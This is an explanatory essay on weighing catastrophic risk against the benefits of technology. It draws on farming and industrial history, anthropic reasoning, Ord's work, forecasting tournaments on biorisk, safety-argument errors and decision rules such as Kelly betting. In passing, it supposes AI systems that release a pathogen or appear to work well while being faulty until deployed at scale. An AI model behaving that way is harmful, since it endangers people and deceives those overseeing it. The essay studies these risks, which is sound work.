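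Archaeologists can partly check the claim about farming, because hunger and illness in childhood tend to produce shorter adults. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, research in the 1980s linked the arrival of farming in many places to shorter adults and more bone disease, and later studies have largely confirmed the loss of height. Early farmers ate a narrower range of nutrients, ran a greater risk of famine and caught more infections in their permanent settlements. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses across Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of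 gradual recovery.

In some regions, however, height stayed the same or rose. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that in many places people had begun to get smaller before they took up farming. Genes also explain part of the difference, so shorter farmers were not always sicker. Ancient DNA in *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* indicates that European hunter-gatherers were genetically taller than early farmers. The evidence supports Manheim's view that early farmers were often less healthy, but it is weaker on how long they lived.

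Whether farming harmed them is a further question. Farming helped raise the world's population from perhaps 5 million to over 200 million by Roman times. On an impersonal view, the extra lives count in its favour if they were worth living. A strict person-affecting view has trouble saying that farming harmed anyone born after the first few generations, because those people would not have existed without it (the non-identity problem).

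Manheim overstates factory employment when he writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. That figure is closer to the share of workers employed in industry of any kind, many of whom worked at home or in small workshops. Textile mills, the typical factories of the day, employed about 420,000 people in 1839, when the United Kingdom had more than 26 million people.

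The "urban penalty", meaning the shorter lives of people in towns, was severe. The statistician William Farr calculated that in 1841 a newborn could expect to live about 45 years in Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. But life expectancy in England and Wales as a whole reached about 41 in the 1820s and hardly changed until around 1870, so deaths did not shoot up across the country in the middle of the century, contrary to what Manheim suggests. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in the large provincial cities fell from 35 to 29 between the 1820s and the 1830s. The earlier figure is less certain, because England did not begin civil registration of deaths until 1837.

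Wages followed a similar course. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 per cent. Wages caught up later in the century, but two generations of workers gained little from the new machines, and many of them moved to places where their children were more likely to die. Knowable Magazine reports that Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson draw a lesson from this period: governments must act deliberately if people are to share widely in the benefits of AI.

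Manheim makes an exception for vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, which helped people at once and went on helping them. Refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles may belong with them. He reasons that a vaccine directly helps its recipient, whereas a technology that changes production or coordination also changes who has power, and people who are already powerful tend to gain most. AI would belong with the disruptive technologies. Its benefits so far do not reassure him, because at first farming also provided more food, and industry provided jobs and cheap goods. If superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, he gives two-to-one odds that people will widely agree it was clearly net-negative at some point.

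One reader of the essay objected that large cities had been deadly since Roman times, so industry enlarged an old problem. The same reader doubted that London had needed to wait so long for better sewers, since the Romans had built aqueducts. If London could have built them sooner, part of the harm came from neglect rather than technology. Another objection was that electricity and telephones had reached people with far less harm of this kind. Manheim replied that the case of electrification without computers was arguable, but that it was a much smaller revolution. Another reader questioned the exception for sanitation, saying that in some countries it arrived before modern farming and let the population outgrow its food supply. A third reader asked for evidence of this.

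Five cases chosen to make a point cannot establish a base rate, and Manheim acknowledges that the sample is small. But they do show that a technology can raise living standards over two centuries and still leave a worker in Liverpool in 1841 worse off. Even if a technology is presumed to be beneficial in the long run, it doesn't follow that it will benefit people alive now.

### Which past cases count?

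Forecasting from past cases requires deciding which ones are similar enough to use. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. For AI, this choice changes the forecast almost completely.

Some critics argue that judging "technology" as a single class is a "bucket error", which means treating different things as if they were the same. Vaccines, ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses have little in common except that people made them by applying knowledge. If AI belongs in this broad class, the record is favourable. If it is more like a weapon, the relevant precedents include nerve gas and engineered germs, and few people think the treaties against those have slowed progress. If advanced AI is more like the arrival of a cleverer species, the precedents are worse still. Many large mammals died out after humans reached Australia and the Americas, although scientists disagree about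 how much hunting and climate each contributed.

Some people defend using the broad class because it contains many more cases, and because someone free to choose a narrow class can get almost any result. People may also be too pessimistic about new technologies, even while they happily rely on those of the previous decade. A rule that technology is usually good could correct for this pessimism, provided that people drop the rule when the evidence against it is strong enough. But a larger sample helps only if its cases resemble the new one.

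Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its irreversible, worldwide side effects, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on productivity and work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones because AI is the latest stage of the same fifty-year development. Using several reference classes seems more sensible than looking for one correct class, since the history of office computers can be a good guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether anyone will lose control of it.

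Even a base rate from the right reference class would not settle the expected value, because it measures how often technologies turn out well and omits the size of the benefits and harms. The imaginary 99-to-1 technology is net-negative in expectation, yet it fits a record in which 99 out of 100 technologies were beneficial. Someone can therefore consistently believe that AI will probably do good and that the risk is too high. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also questions the comparison with past technologies, arguing that AI might change what it means to be human more than any of them did, in which case no class of past inventions contains a close match.

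### A record written by survivors

The historical record could not contain human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the worst dangers look rarer than they are. They write mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions.

Their simplest model has one period of history and one possible eruption. The eruption has a probability $P$ of 0.5, and humanity has a probability $Q$ of 0.1 of surviving it. Imagine 100 such worlds. Fifty have no eruption, and of the fifty that do, only five still have people in them. So 55 worlds contain someone to study the past, and five of those people find traces of an eruption:

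$$P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true probability is one in two, 5.5 times as high. This gap grows as the event gets deadlier. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that for events certain to wipe out humanity, people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of safety. A world as dangerous as the one in the model would survive ten such periods only about one time in 400, while a world without eruptions would always survive them. The fact that life has lasted for a very long time is therefore a reason to suspect that fatal eruptions are rare.

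Thomas supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would be alive whatever happened to Earth. Jill studies Earth's history, finds no fatal eruption over many generations, and reasonably concludes that the risk is low. Jack knows the same facts about Earth. He could not have observed a fatal eruption, but Thomas sees no reason why this should change what Jack can conclude from those facts.

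On Thomas's account, the figure of 5.5 is correct if Jack already knew that the chance of an eruption was one in two. Given that he survived, he should then expect to find fewer past eruptions than that chance implies. But if he has to estimate the chance from the eruptions he finds, his survival also makes a low chance more likely, and the two effects cancel. The observed frequency over a long record is then a fair guide to the chance. Thomas acknowledges that this argument depends on a disputed view about what people can infer from their own existence, but it is persuasive for natural hazards.

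The history of technology offers much less comfort about new technologies, because their record is short. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If those weapons had carried a constant 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of surviving this long, since $0.99^{81} \approx 0.44$. So survival to date is only weak evidence against a risk that almost everyone would find intolerable. AI that outperforms people at nearly everything has no record yet.

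### When faster progress brings the end closer

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by Forethought, that speeding up technological progress could be a mistake even if technology has made life better and will continue to do so. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, permanently one year ahead of where it would have been.

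The usual argument is that this must be good, because if the quality of life rises over time, being a year ahead makes almost every later year better. Ord objects that humanity will not last for ever, so the result depends on what happens to the end date. Suppose, for example, that humanity has five years left and that the quality of life would be 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on.

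| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Speed-up, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Speed-up, end comes one year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

With a fixed end date, people skip a year at today's standard and gain an extra year at the highest standard. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the year at today's standard and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

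The same reasoning works for any rising curve. In his chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time. If $q(t)$ is the quality of life at time $t$ and the end comes at time $T$, then with a fixed end date a one-year advance changes the total by

$$\int_T^{T+1} q(t)\,dt - \int_0^1 q(t)\,dt$$

which is positive if the last year is better than the first. If progress itself causes the end, the first term disappears and only the loss remains.

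The death of the sun or an asteroid strike would come at the same time whatever people invented, but nuclear war, exhausted resources or a fatal new technology might come sooner if progress were faster. Ord does not say which kind of end is likelier, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He argues that the value of faster progress depends on whether it would bring humanity's end sooner, a question that historians who document past improvements have not addressed.

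The sizes of the gain and the loss matter as well as the odds. Let $p$ be the probability that progress sets the end date, and let $q_{\text{now}}$ and $q_{\text{end}}$ be the quality of life in the first year and in the extra final year. The expected change is then

$$(1-p)\,q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{now}}$$

In the example, speeding up is worthwhile unless $p$ exceeds five in six. If the final year would be 100 times as good as the present one, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. This counts in favour of progress, but it assumes that progress only changes the date of the end. If faster progress also made a catastrophe more likely to happen at all, for instance by leaving less time to prepare, humanity could lose every later year instead of just one.

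An economist could defend the usual argument by discounting the future, so that losses in the distant future would hardly count. Ord finds this troubling because it would justify progress by impatience, at the expense of the last people to live. He is more open to "differential progress", which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. But if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything. This could be a reason to delay some science and technology while moral and institutional progress catches up.

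Another answer is that faster progress might make humanity last longer. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, points to work by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. Clancy describes an early version of their model, in which economic growth makes the world more dangerous but also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety. The model includes a "time of perils", when people can destroy themselves but do not yet invest much in protection. Faster growth would shorten this period, so there would be fewer years in which they might destroy themselves.

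This works only if protection eventually improves faster than the dangers grow, and Clancy says nobody knows whether it will. Ord would be delighted if someone showed that progress lengthens humanity's future, but he points out that this would be a new argument. That argument would depend on a forecast about safety, which nobody can derive from two centuries of rising incomes.

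## How is a small chance of catastrophe weighed against ordinary benefits?

No one can infer from past progress how likely a new technology is to cause a catastrophe. An analyst can still calculate the break-even probability, at which the expected harm would equal the expected benefit. It depends only on the sizes of the benefit and the catastrophe.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a technology brings a benefit $B$ unless it causes a catastrophe of size $L$, and that the catastrophe has a probability $p$. The expected value is then $(1-p)B - pL$, which is zero when

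$$p^* = \frac{B}{B+L} \approx \frac{B}{L}$$

The shorter form is accurate enough when the catastrophe is much larger than the benefit. If the technology would save 50 million lives and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the break-even probability is 50 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.6 per cent. The technology is therefore worth having at a risk of one in 1,000 but not at one in 50.

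If the catastrophe would also prevent a trillion future lives, and those lives count, the break-even probability falls to about 0.005 per cent. Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that at least $10^{16}$ people could still live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. With that many lives at stake, a risk of one in 200 million would cancel the benefit.

| Lives saved | 8 billion lives at stake | A trillion future lives as well | $10^{16}$ lives at stake |
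|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 1 in 320 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| 50 million | 1 in 160 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Doubling the benefit has the same effect on the result as halving the size of the catastrophe. But careful estimates of the benefit seldom differ by more than a factor of a few, while defensible values for the future can differ by a factor of a million. The choice between a person-affecting and an impersonal view therefore usually matters much more than further research into the benefits.

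A calculation that counts the future lives a catastrophe would prevent should also count the future lives the technology would save. Suppose the trillion future people live over the next 10,000 years, and the technology saves 50 million lives in each century. The benefit grows to 5 billion lives, and the break-even probability rises back to about 0.5 per cent. Few technologies would add that much, since someone would probably have found another way to save the same people within a few decades.

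The break-even probability is useful only alongside an estimate of the real risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem of estimating that risk with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which went ahead despite warnings from engineers. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Analysts often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice and has its own risks.

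### What forecasters think

Engineered germs have never killed a large share of humanity, so nobody can calculate how often this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get the best available guesses in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute describe the results for disease in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk.

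Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the tournament worked. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams. Finally, they saw what other teams had written. They could change their forecasts after each stage. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but it could not wait until 2100 to reward the long-range forecasts, so for some questions it also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

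The table gives the median final forecasts of the probability that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Type of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Biorisk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Biorisk experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

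*The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters failed to converge, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. For engineered pathogens, the experts' forecasts were about five times as high as the superforecasters' for 2030 and 2050, and two and a half times as high for 2100.

The disagreement about extinction was much larger. The organisers asked about it in separate surveys, not in the debates, in case participants gave one another dangerous ideas. After the tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 1.01 per cent chance that pathogens of either kind would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.012 per cent, about 84 times lower. Only seven biorisk experts answered that survey.

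If a technology that saves 50 million lives were responsible for this entire risk, its break-even probability would be 0.6 per cent, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. The experts' figure is above that and the superforecasters' figure is far below it. If a trillion future lives count too, the break-even probability falls below both figures, and the technology would be net-negative whichever group is right.

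Forecasters disagreed partly about which past events to count. For biological weapons, some counted only successful attacks, while others included failed ones. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a sufficiently deadly virus, and about why a state would want a weapon it could not aim. For natural pandemics, most teams started from a historical risk of around 0.3 per cent a year, which implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100, and many then lowered their estimate because of vaccines and better medicine.

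Oddly, the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack. Williams suggests that one group may not have connected its overall estimate with its estimates for these routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the near future. The institute recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most people in their field.

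### When the safety argument might be wrong

Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. This is far smaller than any break-even probability in the table above, but it is reliable only if the physicists made no serious mistake.

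Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes. Let $r$ be the risk given in a safety report, which is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

$$p = (1-f)\,r + f\,q$$

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the published figure, and it would stay above one in a million even if the report's own estimate were much smaller.

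A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on them.

Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out heat from radioactivity, which physicists did not yet know about. The designers of the Castle Bravo test had an adequate theory, but their model was wrong about lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

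Physicists made such a mistake about an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York. They argued that it must be safe because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But only survivors can study such a record, so it was weaker evidence than the physicists assumed. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

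The Brookhaven safety argument was flawed, but its conclusion may well have been right, so a flaw does not necessarily mean danger. The formula is useful here, but its floor depends on $q$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is the number people know least about. If $q$ were one in a billion rather than one in 1,000, the second term would hardly matter.

Ord and colleagues reject the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should accept safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example rises from one in a billion to about one in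 10 million.

A good way to lower the floor is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion, because a mistake in one would leave the others intact. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings did this for the Geneva collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would quickly evaporate; that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown such black holes to be harmless; and that if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

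There was less evidence that the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, would be safe. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere in a report the following year. Air would keep burning only if reactions between nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. The physicists found that the losses were always greater, even assuming nitrogen was far more reactive than seemed likely. At the worst temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but the bombs they were considering could not heat the air that much. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

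According to an interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton would have called off the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit allows about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. If a flaw in the calculation would have meant a one in 100 chance of disaster, the physicists would have needed to be at least 99.97 per cent sure that there was no flaw to stay within Compton's limit.

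### When the expected loss has no limit

An expected loss can grow without limit even when the model is sound. The economist Martin Weitzman called one such result the "dismal theorem" in a 2009 paper on climate change.

The theorem concerns how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poor, so the answer depends heavily on the chance that future people will be very poor. Suppose that each time consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, each step adds only 0.4 times as much to the expected value of the dollar, and the total is finite. If each further halving is a third as likely, each step adds 4/3 times as much as the last, and the total is infinite:

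$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{4}{10}\right)^k = \frac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^k = \infty$$

A distribution has a "fat tail" if probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman argued that limited evidence produces such tails. Suppose that the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare. Nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is, and averaging over the possible widths, including very wide ones, gives a distribution with fatter tails. In Weitzman's model, each further halving of consumption eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, so the expected loss is infinite. More data make the tail smaller, but no finite amount of data makes the expected loss finite.

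Weitzman's result requires that consumption can fall towards zero and that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as it does. He also considered an unusual policy, which transfers a guaranteed amount of consumption to the future even if people then are almost destitute.

William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, objected that these conditions were too special. If an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, people should give up nearly everything to avoid even a tiny risk of losing it all. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids, pandemics and particle colliders, and no society could spend nearly everything on each of them. He also pointed out that people can learn how bad climate change is likely to be and cut emissions before the worst happens.

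The economist Antony Millner reviewed the criticisms in 2013 and thought that the objections to Weitzman's fat tails and choice of policy were valid only against the original, narrow version of the theorem. An extended version could avoid them. But he agreed that the theorem depends on how the model values the worst outcomes, and argued that economists' usual measures of welfare deal poorly with catastrophes that change the number of people. He proposed an alternative measure, based on work in population ethics, that gives catastrophes less weight.

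If the loss from a catastrophe were infinite, the break-even probability would be zero, so even the smallest risk would rule a technology out. Nordhaus's criticism is a good reason to reject that conclusion, but choosing a finite loss still requires a judgment about how bad it would be for humanity to end.

### A complete attempt

Clancy applies these ideas to science as a whole. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know whether it should help speed up science. The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released Mike Hinge's (2024) and Gregory Lewis's (2024) evaluations of the paper in November 2024, and Clancy (2024) responded in December.

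In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagines that better ways of choosing research projects speed up science by 10 per cent, so that after about ten years it is a year ahead. A cheap method of engineering viruses that would have arrived in year ten now arrives in year nine. Funders can avoid some dangerous projects, but they cannot always tell where research will lead. Video games created demand for fast, cheap chips, which later helped make large language models possible.

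In Clancy's model, a "time of perils" begins around 2038, when advances in biology let more people make deadly viruses. From then on, everyone faces an extra risk of death each year. Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays the danger by a year but also delays new medicines and higher incomes.

He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child is born just as the time of perils begins. Let $d$ be the extra risk of death per year, and let the child and a future grandchild each have a lifetime of value $U$. If science does not pause, the child lives through one more dangerous year. An early death would also prevent the grandchild's life, so the expected cost is $2dU$. The benefits arrive more slowly and go only to the grandchild, whose life improves by a proportion $x$ through higher income and $y$ through better health. The break-even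 risk is therefore

$$d^* = \frac{x+y}{2} = \frac{0.125\% + 0.261\%}{2} \approx 0.2\%$$

The value of $x$ comes from Clancy's estimate that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 per cent. He values a year of healthy life at 2 units and a 0.25 per cent rise in income at 0.0025 units, so the rise is worth 0.125 per cent of a healthy year. For $y$, he notes that life expectancy worldwide has risen by about 0.34 years each year, and attributes 56 per cent of that gain to science.

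The full model covers the whole world's population and assumes that research takes 74 years to benefit the average person, with about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world. An engineered virus, by contrast, could spread in weeks. Clancy also reduces the weight of future effects by 2 per cent a year. He does this because something like transformative AI could make past trends useless for predicting future people's lives, not because he thinks those people matter less. In the version he thinks most realistic for health, the break-even risk is about 0.13 per cent a year.

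Clancy estimates the actual risk from the tournament's forecasts. The forecasters estimated the chances of pandemics rather than yearly death rates, so he had to make further assumptions, such as that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity kill 2 per cent on average. The forecasts then imply an extra risk of death of 0.0021 per cent a year according to the superforecasters, and 0.0385 per cent according to the biorisk experts. He calculates that this is equivalent to an additional Covid-19 pandemic, with deaths at the 2021 level, every 48 years using the superforecasters' figure, or every two and a half years using the experts' figure.

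Both figures are well below 0.13 per cent, so if extinction is left out, faster science is worthwhile whichever group is right. If the superforecasters are right, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning 50,000 dollars a year, and 48 times as much if the experts are.

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
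| Good done by a dollar of science, compared with giving it away | 68 times | 48 times |
| Risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Break-even value of the future, in years of the world's present welfare | About 19,000 | About 95 |

The last two rows include the risk of extinction. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of world welfare at today's population and living standards. If the superforecasters are right, his figures imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. Dividing 0.03 by the extinction risk they forecast gives a break-even value for the future of about 19,000 years. If the experts are right, a year of science is worth about 8 days and the break-even value is only about 95 years.

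On the experts' figures, faster science is net-negative if humanity's future is worth more than 95 years of present welfare. Most people who expect humanity to survive the next few decades would probably value it at more than that. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is 19,000 years, so the answer depends on how much weight we give the distant future. If the population stayed the same and incomes grew by 1 per cent a year, the future would be worth that much only at a discount rate of about 0.05 per cent or lower.

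Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have understood the arguments better, but predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting disasters. He also suspects that some people are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave an estimate 14 times as high as the least worried third did for the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, would kill a tenth of humanity. Pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while forecasting tournaments penalise people for being wrong. However, tournaments seldom penalise superforecasters for underestimating very rare disasters.

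His third piece of evidence is a 2014 report in which specialists estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one took place. This is weak evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic, because if attacks occurred independently at the predicted rate, there would be one or none about a quarter of the time.

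Clancy gives the experts a 25 per cent chance of being right. Even if they are, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science would not help. If the discoveries have not been made, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science creates a serious extra risk of extinction.

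He recognises that the loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he does not calculate an overall expected value because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. In a rough calculation from his figures, multiplying 6 per cent by the experts' extinction risk gives about one in 70,000. If a year of science is worth 0.03 years of world welfare, faster science becomes net-negative once the future is worth more than about 2,000 such years. However, his figures also imply an equal 6 per cent chance that the experts are right and faster science reduces the risk of extinction. A large enough reduction could cancel the loss or turn it into a gain.

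## Should expected value decide when the loss could be irreversible?

Someone who knew the exact chance of a catastrophe would still have to decide how to respond to it. Maximising expected value means choosing the option with the best average outcome, however bad its worst outcome is. Several other decision rules give the worst outcome more weight, especially when nobody could recover from it.

### One gamble, six rules

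Suppose a society can adopt a new technology fully, adopt it on a limited scale, or decline it. Nobody knows yet whether it is safe. The numbers measure how good each outcome would be for the people alive now, where 100 is life as it is and 0 is everyone's death.

| Option | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 200 | 0 |
| Limited adoption | 130 | 80 |
| Decline | 100 | 100 |

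If there is a 70 per cent chance that the technology is safe, full adoption has an expected value of 140, limited adoption 115 and rejection 100. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore adopt it fully and accept a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 0 for full adoption, 80 for limited adoption and 100 for declining the technology, so the society declines it. Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best the society could have had in the same circumstances, and minimises the largest shortfall. Full adoption and declining could each fall short by 100, but limited adoption by at most 70, so the society chooses limited adoption. A ruin rule excludes any option that could kill everyone and then maximises expected value among the rest. The Kelly rule, which comes from gambling, maximises the average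 logarithm of the outcome. It also excludes full adoption, because the outcome could be zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule that gives good outcomes less weight than their probability. If an option yields at least $x$, and has a probability $p$ of yielding a better outcome $y$, a cautious person might value it at

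$$x + p^2\,(y-x)$$

With a 70 per cent chance of safety, $p^2$ is 0.49. Full adoption is then worth 98, limited adoption 104.5 and declining 100. The next table shows the choice under each rule as the chance of safety changes.

| Rule | 30% chance of safety | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Decline | Full | Full |
| Buchak's rule, with $p^2$ | Decline | Limited | Full |
| Kelly rule | Decline | Limited | Limited |
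| Ruin rule | Decline | Limited | Limited |
| Minimax regret | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Maximin | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Maximin and minimax regret do not use probabilities, so they would give the same result even if the chance of safety were one in a million.

### Kelly betting

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that she can repeat many times. Suppose she has a 75 per cent chance of winning each time, and a win doubles her stake. Every $1 she stakes becomes $1.50 on average, so she would maximise her expected winnings by staking everything every time. If she started with $1,000, she would have about $7,600 on average after five bets. But this average combines a 24 per cent chance of having $32,000 with a 76 per cent chance of having nothing. After 50 bets, she would have about one chance in 1.8 million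 of having any money left.

If she stakes a fraction $f$ of her money each time, a win multiplies her money by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. With a probability $p$ of winning, the long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f = 2p-1$, so with a 75 per cent chance of winning she should stake half her money. The most likely result of five bets, four wins and a loss, would leave her with about 2,500 dollars. If she staked more than about 84 per cent each time, her money would shrink in the long run even though every bet was in her favour.

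In a 2023 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that science and technology are excellent bets, which society should take whenever it stakes much less than everything. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that campaigners against nuclear power felt sure they were saving the world but made it depend more on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, reasoning that building reactors at full speed might have caused one or two more disasters like Chernobyl, but that people would have recovered, as they mostly did from leaded petrol and CFCs. He did not extend this reasoning to technologies that could destroy the world, because developing one stakes everything at once.

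Alexander imagines trying ten technologies, each with an even chance of going well or badly. If they are like nuclear power, a few people die in accidents and everyone else probably ends up safe and rich. If they are like AI, there is one chance in 1,024 of extraordinary abundance, and otherwise everyone dies. This result depends heavily on the even odds. If each of the ten had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. Alexander does not rule out ever building advanced AI. He finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries and dies of something else a century or two later.

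One objection is that Kelly's rule was designed for long series of bets. As the number of bets grows, someone who follows it becomes almost certain to finish ahead of someone who always stakes a different fraction, but this is little help with a choice made only once. The rule also maximises expected value for anyone who values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is equally welcome. That is plausible for money but much less so for lives, since saving a second million people is as good as saving the first. If each extra unit is worth as much as the last, staking everything does maximise expected value.

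Another objection is that declining a technology is also a gamble, because the technology might have prevented a pandemic or a war. A laboratory also cannot end the gamble by giving up AI research, since that does not stop its rivals. Some of Alexander's readers added that AI research consists of many projects, so society could start with a little and do more if it goes well, much as Kelly would advise. This works if early failures are small and easy to notice. Alexander worries that a faulty AI would appear to work well until millions of copies were in use.

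### The precautionary principle

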